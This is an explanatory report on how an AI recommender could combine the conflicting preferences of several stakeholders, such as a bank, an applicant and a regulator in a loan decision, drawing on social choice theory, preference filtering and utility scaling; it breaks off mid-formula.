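# Combining conflicting stakeholder preferences into a single AI recommendation

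## What the recommender has to decide, and the example used throughout

Preference aggregation is the task of turning the preferences of several parties into one decision for all of them. An AI system faces this task whenever it recommends a single action that affects parties who want different things. A standard case is advising a bank on a loan application. The bank wants its money back, the applicant wants the loan, and a financial regulator wants credit to reach people who need it without putting the financial system at risk. The AI system can recommend only one action, and usually at least one party would have preferred another.

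The theory of combining preferences is much older than AI. Condorcet and Borda defended rival voting systems in eighteenth-century France, and in the mid-twentieth century the economist Kenneth Arrow began to ask which of all possible procedures meet a given list of requirements. This work grew into social choice theory, which now extends well beyond elections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field also covers the decisions of courts and expert panels and the ranking of states of society by how well people fare in them.

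Lending is one setting among several. A health service that decides which families get home visits for their infants has to consider the parents, its own budget and fairness across the population. A restaurant app may have to find one place for two people with opposite tastes. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives the example of an assistant that helps a family plan a holiday. It also covers language models, which may involve the most people. Developers train these models partly on the judgements of annotators, who compare two answers and pick the better one. Annotators disagree, but the finished model still has to answer, so training combines their preferences whether or not anyone chose a method.

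### From a prediction to a recommendation

A conventional decision-support system estimates whether the applicant will repay and recommends lending if repayment is likely enough. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) objected that this leaves out how much the different people affected value the outcome. They proposed a framework, since revised, that keeps the prediction and then takes the parties' preferences into account.

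The designer first lists the affected parties. A party can be any "real or symbolic entity" that the decisions influence, so a regulator qualifies even though it doesn't sign the loan contract. The designer then lists the possible actions, the possible outcomes and the context, which is whatever the system knows about the case before it acts. Vineis and colleagues built their loan example on public data from the lender Lending Club. The system can recommend granting the loan, granting a lower amount or refusing. The possible outcomes are full repayment, partial repayment and no repayment. The context is the applicant's credit score, income, financial history and demographic details.

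A model trained on past cases then predicts the probability of each outcome under each action, written $P(o \mid x, a)$. This is the chance of outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$ in context $x$. The model needs to include the action because it changes the probabilities; a smaller loan, for example, is easier to pay back.

Next, each party gets a reward function, a numerical score for how good an action and its outcome are for that party. Vineis and colleagues write it $R_i(x, a, o)$ for party $i$ and keep it between 0 and 1. Three actions and three outcomes give each party nine scores, so the lending case, with its three parties, needs 27 scores for every applicant. Three of each party's nine scores pair a refusal with a repayment outcome. These only make sense as scores for what the applicant would have done with the money, which a bank that refuses never sees.

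Experts can write down a party's scores as rules, or a second model can learn them from past cases in which that party's scores are on record. In an earlier version of the paper, a designer could also generate them by prompting a language model to imitate a type of party. For their experiments, Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions themselves, from rules of thumb about what banks, applicants and regulators typically want, and added random noise. They acknowledge this, and they put the question of how to find out what real parties want outside the scope of the paper. Since no applicant took part in the experiments, "participatory" in the paper's subtitle describes what somebody could do with the framework.

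Predictions and rewards together give the expected reward, which is a party's reward for an action averaged over the possible outcomes by their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i(a \mid x)] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x, a)\, R_i(x, a, o)$$

Suppose the model predicts that a certain applicant, given the full loan, will repay all of it with probability 0.25, part of it with probability 0.25, and nothing with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the bank scores these outcomes 1, 0.2 and 0. Then the bank's expected reward for the full loan is

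$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.30.$$

For a safer applicant, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the same three scores would give 0.64 because the forecast is different, even though the bank's preferences are the same.

The model returns probabilities, and this affects the result. Some predictors return only the most likely outcome, and the framework then uses the party's reward for that outcome alone. With such a predictor, the bank's figure for the full loan to the first applicant would drop from 0.30 to 0, because the most likely outcome is no repayment. The choice of predictor would therefore change how much the bank appears to lose, even though nobody would normally think of this technical choice as one about the bank's interests.

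Repeating the calculation for every party and action fills a table with one expected reward in each cell. An aggregation rule (Vineis and colleagues call it a "compromise function") uses the table to give each action a single score, and the action with the highest score becomes the recommendation. Some rules need further inputs, such as a weight for each party or the reward each party would get without a compromise.

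The user gives the framework a list of candidate rules and a list of measures for judging them, such as accuracy, total profit, and the gap in approval rates between demographic groups, and decides how much each measure counts. The framework tests every candidate on past cases held back from training, and rescales each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then adds up each candidate's weighted scores and applies the rule with the highest total to new applicants. Users can also see the full ranked list.

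This is tidy, but it only moves the hard choice elsewhere. A user who cares mostly about profit can end up with a different rule from one who cares mostly about the gap between groups, and the framework provides no way to decide which user is right. Also, because the rescaling runs from the worst candidate to the best, removing a bad rule from the list can change which of the remaining rules wins, even though their performance hasn't changed.

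### One loan, two defensible answers

This example returns to the first applicant, who will probably not repay in full. The expected rewards below are invented, and the bank's 0.30 for the full loan comes from the calculation above.

| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| Smaller loan | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
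| Refusal | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.05 |

The bank would rather refuse, since it expects to lose money. The applicant wants the full loan, and the regulator prefers the smaller one because it extends credit with less risk. Rewards stop at 1, so the applicant's average can be 1.00 only if the applicant gives the top score to every possible outcome, including the one where nothing gets repaid. Real borrowers have reasons to fear default, but Vineis and colleagues make a similar assumption in a variant of their lending case, where the applicant cares about approval however likely repayment is.

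Now add up each row. The full loan comes first with 1.90, the smaller loan gets 1.80 and refusal 1.25, so a system that adds rewards will recommend the full loan. A system that looks after the worst-off party will do something else. Under the full loan the worst-off party is the bank, at 0.30. Under the smaller loan it is the bank again, at 0.50, and under refusal it is the applicant, at 0.05. The worst-off party does best under the smaller loan, and that is what the second system recommends. (People who favour helping the worst-off may not have had a bank in mind. The rule sees only the numbers.)

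The disagreement is easiest to see in the move from the full loan to the smaller one, where the bank gains 0.20, the regulator gains 0.10 and the applicant loses 0.40. Adding these changes gives a net loss of 0.10, which favors the full loan. But someone who puts the worst-off party first would choose the smaller loan, because the bank has only 0.30 under the full loan, while the applicant still has 0.60 under the smaller one.

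The two systems would recommend different loans even if every number in the table were exactly right, because they follow different rules on whether a large loss to one party can outweigh smaller gains to the others. A better predictor would improve the probabilities, and careful interviews might improve the rewards. Either could change the table, but more data can't settle which rule to use. The Stanford chapter makes the same point about voting, where the same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. It concludes that the choice of an aggregation method "is itself a value judgment".

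### Rankings, rules and weights

The table gives rewards as numbers, but much of social choice theory uses only rankings, which record the order in which each party places the actions. The bank ranks refusal first, then the smaller loan, then the full loan. The applicant's ranking is the reverse, and the regulator's is smaller loan, full loan, refusal. Converting rewards to a ranking discards the size of the differences between them. Going from the full loan to the smaller one lowers the applicant's reward by 0.40 and raises the regulator's by 0.10, but in the rankings each change is one place.

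Arrow deliberately worked with rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that he thought that even if we could measure how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, we couldn't meaningfully compare those strengths between people. Both systems above make such comparisons. One adds the bank's 0.30 to the applicant's 1.00, and the other checks which of the two is lower. If Arrow was right, neither operation is meaningful, and keeping every score between 0 and 1 doesn't by itself answer his objection.

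An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes all the parties' rewards or rankings and returns one action, or sometimes a lottery over actions. The standard definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, treats a rule as a pure mapping from inputs to outputs, so two programs with different code are the same rule if they always give the same answer. Three parties who each rank three actions without ties can do so in $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ combinations. A rule has to name one of the three actions for each combination, so there are $3^{216}$ possible rules, or about $10^{103}$. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that always refuses the loan or the one that always picks the bank's least preferred action.

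Many of the sensible rules allow weights. A weight multiplies a party's reward before the rule combines the rewards. Plain addition sets every weight to 1, which is also a choice. If the bank's weight is 2 and the others stay at 1, the totals become 2.20 for the full loan, 2.30 for the smaller loan and 2.05 for refusal, and the recommendation switches to the smaller loan. So two people can agree on the whole table and on adding the rewards, but still disagree about the loan because they weight the parties differently.

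### The Pareto condition

There are $10^{103}$ candidate rules, so theorists narrow the field by stating requirements that any acceptable rule should meet. The least controversial is the Pareto condition, which requires the rule to rank action $a$ above action $b$ whenever every party prefers $a$, meaning that each party's expected reward is higher under $a$ than under $b$.

If the bank could also offer the smaller loan after a three-month delay, the expected rewards would be 0.45 for the bank, 0.50 for the applicant and 0.65 for the regulator. All three would do better if the smaller loan were paid out immediately, so the Pareto condition excludes any rule that would recommend the delayed loan instead.

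The condition can't decide the original case because, for any two of the three actions in the table, each is preferred by at least one party. The applicant prefers the full loan to the smaller one and either loan to refusal, and the bank's order is the reverse. Adding the rewards and prioritizing the worst-off party both satisfy the condition, since an improvement for every party raises both the total and the lowest reward.

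Philosophers have found a problem case even for this mild requirement. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off, each because he overestimates his own chance of winning. No single forecast of the duel could justify both preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such "spurious unanimity" as a possible reason to set the condition aside. The framework of Vineis and colleagues avoids this problem because it calculates every party's expected reward from the same predicted probabilities. The bank and the applicant therefore can't both favour a loan because of incompatible forecasts, though they can still both favour it because of a bad forecast they share.

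## Deciding who counts, and which of their preferences count

A designer chose the loan table's columns for a bank, an applicant and a regulator. The designer could have chosen others, such as the bank's depositors or the next applicant in the queue, and the recommendation can change depending on who is included.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute split the design of any AI system that follows a group's combined values into three decisions: standing (whose values to include), measurement (how to find out what those values are), and aggregation (how to combine them). The designer has to make all three at the start. The group can't decide who belongs to it, because someone must first choose whom to ask. For example, when women in the United States first got the vote, men had voted to give it to them.

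### Clients, affected parties and right-holders

The simplest option is to count only the preferences of whoever the system works for. If that is the bank, the other two columns are dropped and refusal wins with 0.80. This can be reasonable, just as a bank's accountant isn't expected to represent the applicant. Baum worries about the harm to everyone else. A self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants may learn to drive fast, which saves them time but leaves other people with the pollution. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of such cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed, which is a large difference across a worldwide fleet. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues more generally that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still be misaligned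 because it serves one group's goals to the detriment of others.

One option is to count everyone the decision affects, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. Theorists usually trace its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. According to Fung and Gray (2024) in *The All-Affected Principle*, Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he immediately listed its awkward consequences. One was a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in US elections.

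A deeper difficulty is that who is affected depends on what gets decided. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out this argument, which comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Suppose one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. If only people who are actually affected may take part, then A was entitled to a say if the first option wins, and B if the second does. Nobody can tell who should have taken part until the decision has been made. Lending has the same problem, because money lent to one applicant isn't available to the next.

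Goodin would include everyone whom any of the options could possibly affect. Because a dollar spent on one thing could have gone to almost anything else, this takes in nearly all of humanity. Goodin accepted that, ideally, nearly everyone on Earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it is made. Since that can't be done, he asked for the closest workable approximation. Lagerspetz replies that there is no way to measure how close an approximation is. If all of humanity can't decide something, it doesn't follow that the next-largest group should, because whatever ruled out the first may also rule out the second. The principle therefore doesn't set the boundary it was meant to set. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower version, which includes only people actually affected, against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent.

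The designer of a recommender is in a somewhat better position than an electorate. The framework of Vineis and colleagues needs a fixed list of actions before it can run, so the designer can ask whom each action would affect and include everyone affected. This avoids the circularity for that list, but it doesn't help people who would have gained from an action left off the list.

Goodin also thought that including too many people does no harm. If a million voters have nothing at stake, he argued, their votes will split about evenly and cancel out, and the thousand who do have something at stake will decide. Under a rule that adds rewards, a party with no stake doesn't affect the ranking at all, because it gives every action the same score, and adding 0.5 to every row of the table leaves the order unchanged. Under other rules, such a party can affect the result. If the designer includes someone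 who is badly off whatever the bank does, with a reward of 0.04 under all three actions, the lowest reward in every row becomes 0.04, and a system that maximizes the lowest reward can't choose between the actions. Lagerspetz also doubts that outsiders are so indifferent in practice. People with no interest at stake often vote on prejudice, or on what he calls "nosy" preferences about how others live, and the million can then outvote the thousand.

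Being affected may not be enough for standing anyway. In an example from *Thesis Proposal Review*, a notice from the Australian National University, Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer will affect Sherlock, but he gets no say in it. An obvious explanation is that the decision is Mary's by right, which suggests counting only parties whose rights the decision has to respect. For the loan, those might be the bank and the applicant, who would both sign the contract. Their columns add up to 1.30 for the full loan, 1.10 for the smaller loan and 0.85 for refusal.

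A test of rights is easy to apply where the law is clear, but it repeats any faults in the law. The all-subjected principle, under which everyone bound by a government's decisions should have a say in them, was partly an answer to this. Lagerspetz quotes the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should have the right to enter the assembly. Women could be executed under the law even though they had no legal right to vote. The principle wouldn't give other borrowers a say in this applicant's loan, however much the loan might cost them, because they aren't bound by the contract.

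A weaker option follows from Fung and Gray's point that decision-makers can have a duty to review how their decisions affect outsiders without giving those outsiders a vote. A recommender could show the loan officer how each action would affect other borrowers but leave their scores out of the total. Most of this literature is about taking part in decisions, though, and having a column in a table of scores is less than that. An applicant with standing still hasn't had a say if the designer made up the applicant's scores.

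### Parties who cannot speak for themselves

Lagerspetz limits the all-affected principle to "competent adults", mainly to avoid other controversies. A recommender that counted only parties able to report their own preferences would exclude many people. Baum notes that about a quarter of the people alive are under 15. Leaving them out may not matter much while their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children, although the young and the old differ on some questions. In the case of home visits for infants, the infants stand to gain the most but can't report their preferences.

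People who don't exist yet have no parents to speak up for them. Baum thinks an AI system that counted only the present generation could let that generation use up resources and leave the damage to an enormous number of successors. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, takes the view that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so the all affected principle doesn't require us to include them. Even if he is right, a designer might want to count them on other grounds. Animals raise the same problem in the present. Baum argues that if robots take over factory farms and learn their values only from humans, they could continue the mistreatment of livestock, or make it worse if the managers they learn from are more callous than the farmhands the robots replace.

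When a party can't report its own preferences, somebody has to report them on its behalf, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. The designer then has to answer the earlier questions again for the proxy, deciding who it should be and how to find out what that person thinks. An adult guessing at a child's wishes can draw on having been a child, but no one has similar experience to draw on when guessing at the wishes of a cow.

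The regulator in the loan table stands in for many people, including savers who would suffer if the bank failed and households that need credit. They are unlikely to answer questions about a single loan, so the table would leave them out without the regulator. But savers and households want different things, so the regulator's scores of 0.60 for the full loan and 0.70 for the smaller one already contain a compromise between them, reached by a rule that nobody has written down. Some of the regulator's concerns are also counted elsewhere in the table, since its wish for credit to reach people overlaps with the applicant's interest and its wish for sound lending overlaps with the bank's. An agency may also have interests of its own. If it gets blamed for bank failures but never for refused loans, it has a reason to score caution highly. In this example, removing the regulator would not change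 the recommendation of a system that adds rewards, because the full loan would still win.

### How a change of membership changes the loan

All of these tests have serious defenders, so a designer has some freedom to choose among them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, catalogued ways to exploit that freedom. Baum defines "manipulation" as any action that shifts the group's combined values in a direction the actor prefers, which includes teaching ethics as well as committing fraud. The catalogue separates manipulation during the system's design from manipulation once it is running. A designer can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or draw group boundaries that favor one side, as in gerrymandering.

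Even after the rules are fixed, people can change the outcome by changing whose values are counted. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans, while a second country spends its money on weapons and kills the first country's population. The system then follows the survivors' values. If AI systems' own values also counted, someone could get the same result by copying software. Milder methods are familiar from elections, such as telling opponents the wrong day to vote. Baum says that few AI systems of this kind exist outside research, so the argument relies mostly on what people have done to elections.

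The most relevant problem for a bank is that a designer can search the defensible tests for standing for one that gives the preferred answer, then cite the principle behind it. Two additions to the loan table show how easy this is. In the first, a consultant points out that the bank's shareholders bear the loss if the loan goes bad, and gives them their own column with the same rewards as the bank. In the second, the designer leaves out the shareholders and adds the bank's other borrowers, who may have to pay higher interest if the bank loses money. These borrowers' rewards are 0.2 for the full loan, 0.5 for the smaller loan and 0.6 for refusal.

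| Action | Original three parties | With shareholders | With other borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Smaller loan | 1.80 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Refusal | 1.25 | 2.05 | 1.85 |

Adding either the other borrowers or the shareholders changes the recommendation from the full loan to the smaller one, but adding the borrowers is better justified because it includes a cost that was missing from the table. The shareholders' loss is mostly already in the bank's column, and counting it twice gives the same totals as the earlier weight of 2 for the bank. If the weights were openly disputed, someone would at least have to justify giving the bank a weight of 2.

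It is not always clear whether a column is a duplicate. Managers and shareholders can want different things, so a separate column for shareholders is sometimes fair. The applicant can also benefit from duplication. If the applicant's family is added alongside the shareholders, with the same scores as the applicant, the full loan leads again by 3.20 to 2.90. Duplicate columns don't affect a system that considers only the lowest reward in each row, because a copy of the bank has the same rewards as the bank.

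### Admitting a party but not all of its preferences

So far, this report has counted every party's preferences in full, including objectionable ones. Baum asks whether serial killers should have standing, and notes that excluding antisocial people requires defining "antisocial", which societies have done very differently over time. An alternative is to include everyone but disregard some of their preferences.

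The economist John Harsanyi proposed two filters of this kind in his essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He started from the principle of preference autonomy, which holds that the final test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants. But people can want things by mistake, so the first filter replaces their "manifest" preferences, which their behaviour reveals, with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a calm state of mind. For example, an applicant who wants the full loan only because they misread the interest rate has a manifest preference for it but not a true one.

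Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected to this first filter, arguing that excluding choices made in rashness or excitement makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat every departure from the textbook model of rational choice as an error and then try to reconstruct what the person really wanted. The filter is easier to justify for the applicant who misread the interest rate, and who would agree about the mistake once somebody pointed it out, than for an applicant who knows the odds and still wants to gamble on a new restaurant.

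Harsanyi's second filter excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are a person's true preferences. He argues that our moral duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt a third. Someone with malicious preferences remains a member of the moral community, though "not with his whole personality".

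The loan table shows why the case for some such filter is strong. Suppose the designer admits fourteen neighbours who mildly dislike the applicant's ethnic group, and each scores refusal at 0.05 and either loan at 0. Together they raise the total for refusal from 1.25 to 1.95, which beats the full loan's 1.90. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses a much older version of this example, in which the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority who find the presence of a small minority disagreeable. The philosopher R. M. Hare had defended utilitarianism by arguing that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi wanted the Jews gone intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that the prejudice needn't be intense if enough people share it, because for any given strength of prejudice, some ratio of persecutors to victims tips the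 total in the persecutors' favour.

Harsanyi lacked a criterion for deciding which preferences count. He mentioned an earlier theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests, but admitted that it offered no clear formal test for telling them apart and left the problem for another occasion. Malice and envy are easy to name, but a neighbour's objection to the loan "because of the parking" is harder to classify.

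The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He argued that counting external preferences makes how well a person does depend on how much others like or respect that person, which fails to treat people as equals. Excluding them would remove the preferences of all fourteen neighbours without any inquiry into their motives, but it would also remove kind preferences. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts a similar result and argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, at least where it doesn't affect the welfare of the person who has it. In the loan case, strictly excluding external preferences would also delete most of the regulator's column, since a regulator's job is to have views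 about what other people get. The designer would then have to include the savers and households as stakeholders in their own right.

Dworkin's remedy was mostly to leave the preferences alone and give people rights that block the decisions such preferences are likely to produce. Goodin preferred to filter preferences before counting them, which he called laundering, and he hoped to justify this using the person's own preferences. Chang quotes him as saying that information about why people want something is "still very much information about individual utilities". For example, a smoker's repeated attempts to quit give us a reason to discount the craving. This approach works less well for the neighbours, who may have no wish to lose their prejudice.

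Ignoring suspect preferences completely also has a drawback. *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (Vallentyne, 1991) shows this with two cases in which Robert chooses whether to play disco or opera for Maria. Robert enjoys both equally as music, and Maria enjoys only disco. Robert also enjoys making Maria listen to something she dislikes, and a filter would remove this enjoyment. In the second case, Maria has a suspect preference too, a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera that outweighs her boredom. Each cell gives Robert's welfare first, then Maria's.

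| Music | Filtered, both cases | Unfiltered, first case | Unfiltered, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Opera | 60 + 0 = 60 | 120 + 0 = 120 | 120 + 70 = 190 |

In the first case the unfiltered totals are equal, so Robert's spite is enough to make opera permissible. Filtering gives the better answer, disco. In the second case filtering still recommends disco, although both of them would be better off with opera by their own standards. This violates the Pareto condition if "prefer" refers to what people actually want.

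Vallentyne's middle course first finds the options the rule would recommend on filtered preferences. It then rejects any option that would leave someone worse off, in unfiltered terms, than every one of those recommended options. If the option with the highest unfiltered total remains, it chooses that one. It rejects opera in the first case, because Maria would fall from 60 to 0, and chooses it in the second. It also rules out refusing the loan to please the fourteen neighbours, because the applicant would fall from 1.00 to 0.05. Vallentyne simply assumes that a designer can separate the suspect part of someone's welfare from the rest, and admits that this is controversial.

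### Tastes that cost too much and hopes that have shrunk

Dworkin also worried about expensive tastes, which can distort the result even without malice. If a society tries to make everyone equally satisfied, someone who cultivates a taste for rare wine gains a claim on more of its resources than someone content with beer. In the loan case, suppose the applicant has come to want marble counters and now scores the smaller loan at 0.10 instead of 0.60. The lowest reward under the smaller loan falls to 0.10, below the bank's 0.30 under the full loan, so the system that favors the worst-off party switches to the full loan at the bank's expense. Vallentyne notes that a filter might discount a taste that someone developed on purpose but not one that comes from an unchosen genetic trait.

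Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have raised the opposite problem. People who have been poor or subordinate for a long time often adjust their desires to what seems possible and report that they are fairly content. An applicant whom lenders have turned away for years might score the full loan at 0.60, the smaller loan at 0.55 and refusal at 0.50. The totals become 1.50, 1.75 and 1.70, so the full loan drops from first place to last because this applicant has learned to expect little. The applicant has no facts wrong and may have thought carefully about the scores, so Harsanyi's first filter might not catch the problem.

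Deleting the adapted scores would make things worse for the applicant, so the designer has to replace them. Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and holding property. A designer could score the loan by what it would let the applicant do. Sen shares the approach but has resisted fixing one list for all purposes, preferring to let public discussion decide what belongs on it.

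The standard objection to such filters is that they let in the designer's values unacknowledged. Somebody has to decide whether the neighbours are prejudiced or worried about parking, and whether the applicant is resigned or just modest. Stanford University's *Whose?*, another chapter of the textbook on preference learning, gives the example of an AI assistant for scientists who review each other's papers. If it helps all reviewers write the way they like, it will help unfair reviewers write unfair reviews more efficiently. If it nudges everyone towards the community's standards, those may be the habits of the dominant group, and the assistant could edit out how junior reviewers or reviewers from under-represented backgrounds judge papers. The chapter recommends following stated preferences by default and overriding them only for specific reasons, such as harm to third parties, with an explanation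 and a way to appeal.

The reply is right about filters, but it doesn't show that leaving them out keeps a designer neutral. Without a filter, fourteen people with a mild dislike can keep someone from getting a loan, and a designer who knows this and does nothing has also made a choice. Running the rule with and without the filter would at least show when the filter changes the recommendation. When it does, the loan officer should be able to see which preference was removed and who decided to remove it.

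## Measuring each party's rewards and putting them on one scale

After deciding whose preferences count, the designer has to fill in each party's rewards in the table. In the loan example, the bank's rewards are 0.30 for the full loan, 0.50 for the smaller loan and 0.80 for refusal. If the designer tries to infer these numbers from the bank's choices, a choice between two actions shows only which one the bank ranks higher. To find out how much higher, the designer can offer the bank gambles.

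In one of them, the bank can make the smaller loan for certain, or accept a gamble that ends in refusal with probability $p$ and in the full loan otherwise. A bank with these rewards is indifferent at $p = 0.4$, because $0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.50$. A bank with rewards of 3, 5 and 8 would also be indifferent at 0.4, and so would one with rewards of 100.3, 100.5 and 100.8. These three banks would make the same choice in every gamble, so no amount of data about choices can show which set of numbers is the true one.

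John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in 1947. Their theorem applies to any party whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. The party can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences don't run in circles. If it prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good to it as $M$. And if it prefers $L$ to $M$, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. For such a party there is a function $u$ (economists call it a utility function, and it does the job of a reward function here) whose expected value is higher for one lottery than another exactly when the party prefers that lottery. The function is not unique, because

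$$u'(a) = \alpha\, u(a) + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

describes the same preferences for any choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The number $\alpha$ sets the unit and $\beta$ sets the zero, and the party's behaviour leaves both open.

The scale and zero point of the bank's rewards don't matter when only the bank's rewards are considered, but the scale determines which option wins when the parties' rewards are summed. If the bank's rewards are multiplied by ten, the totals become 4.60 for the full loan, 6.30 for the smaller one and 8.45 for refusal, so the system recommends refusal even though the bank's preferences haven't changed. Adding a constant to all the bank's rewards doesn't change how the sum ranks the options, but it can affect a system that ranks them by the lowest reward any party receives. If the bank's rewards all rise by 0.50, the bank is no longer the worst-off party under either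 loan, and the two loans tie at 0.60.

A system that adds up rewards must compare gains and losses between parties, while one that protects the worst-off must make level comparisons. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) defines a level comparison as a judgement that one person's welfare under one option is at least as great as another person's under the same or a different option.

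### Comparing one party with another

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, because nobody can look into another person's mind and measure it. He retold a story about an official in India who explained to a Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as a man of the lowest caste. Robbins had no sympathy for this claim, but he couldn't see what fact would refute it. He didn't object to people making such comparisons, which everybody does daily, but he thought the comparisons rest on a moral assumption that economists shouldn't present as a finding.

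Harsanyi was more optimistic and held that we compare two people by imagining ourselves in each person's circumstances, with that person's tastes, and asking which position we would prefer. He believed that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so observers who knew enough about two people should reach the same verdict. Critics reply that two well-informed observers might still prefer different lives. The method is also hard to apply to the loan table, because only one of its parties is a person. A loan officer can try to imagine being the applicant, but a bank has no experiences to imagine, and the officer would have to choose which of its shareholders or depositors to imagine being instead.

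Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal comparisons of the good*, treats the difficulty of comparing one person's good with another's as a lack of knowledge, not an impossibility. If that's right, rough comparisons may be possible where exact ones aren't. Sen worked out how to use rough comparisons in 1970 and called the approach partial comparability. In his example, we can judge that Nero's burning of Rome lowered total welfare without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with the other Romans' losses.

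The idea works quite well on the loan. The designer might think the table's units are about right, but that any party's rewards could need multiplying by something between two-thirds and one and a half. Compared with refusal, the full loan gives the applicant and the regulator 1.15 more between them and the bank 0.50 less. Even if the gains are multiplied by two-thirds and the loss by one and a half, the gains still exceed the loss, by 0.77 to 0.75. The smaller loan also beats refusal throughout this range. Which of the two loans is better depends on which multipliers are correct, so the designer can reject refusal but has no basis for choosing between the loans.

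Another approach is to compare something observable instead, such as income or health. Health economists count quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health scores 1 no matter who lives it. For the loan, the designer could count money, so that a thousand dollars lost by the bank cancels a thousand gained by the applicant. But a thousand dollars presumably matters more to the applicant. The designer can correct for this by giving each extra dollar less weight the richer its owner is, but choosing the weights requires the kind of comparison that counting money was supposed to avoid. An objective measure can also conflict with what a party wants, which is a problem for a system meant to combine preferences.

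### Scaling by range and by spread

Many researchers bypass this debate and convert everyone's rewards to a common scale by formula. The commonest method, range scaling, gives each party's worst option 0 and its best option 1. For a set of options $B$,

$$\hat u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \min_{b \in B} u_i(b)}{\max_{b \in B} u_i(b) - \min_{b \in B} u_i(b)}.$$

Multiplying the bank's rewards by ten no longer changes its scaled values, because the ten appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The earlier gamble measures these scaled values. The bank was indifferent between the smaller loan and the gamble at a probability of 0.4, so the loan's scaled value for the bank is 0.4.

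Adding up range-scaled rewards is called relative utilitarianism. Arrow's theorem shows that a short list of reasonable requirements can't all hold at once. One of them is that the ranking of a set of options must ignore how people feel about anything outside it. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's requirements so that the ranking could respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker versions.

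*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from the economist David Pearce to show why options outside the choice can matter. Under $x$, four kindergarten children each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while a fifth dies of an illness that $y$ would cure. The four prefer $x$ and the fifth prefers $y$, so $x$ looks better if we only count preferences between the two. To capture how much more the fifth child has at stake using preferences alone, we have to add options in which one of the other four children dies, because one more toy is worth almost nothing compared with those.

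A different argument for range scaling appeals to fairness. Karni and Weymark also derive it, by adding to Harsanyi's axioms a requirement of impartiality when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everybody else is indifferent. But the argument is only as good as its measure of "equal strength", which is each person's distance from worst to best.

Sen objected that scaling each person's rewards from 0 to 1 is not the only even-handed choice. One could just as well give the worst option 0 and make each person's rewards add up to 1. Aziz (2019) reports in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that researchers who study how to divide goods among several people commonly do something similar, assuming that each person's utilities for all the items sum to 1. He points out that this assumption needs a justification when people's real utilities don't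 sum to 1.

Variance scaling divides by the spread of a party's rewards instead of their range:

$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

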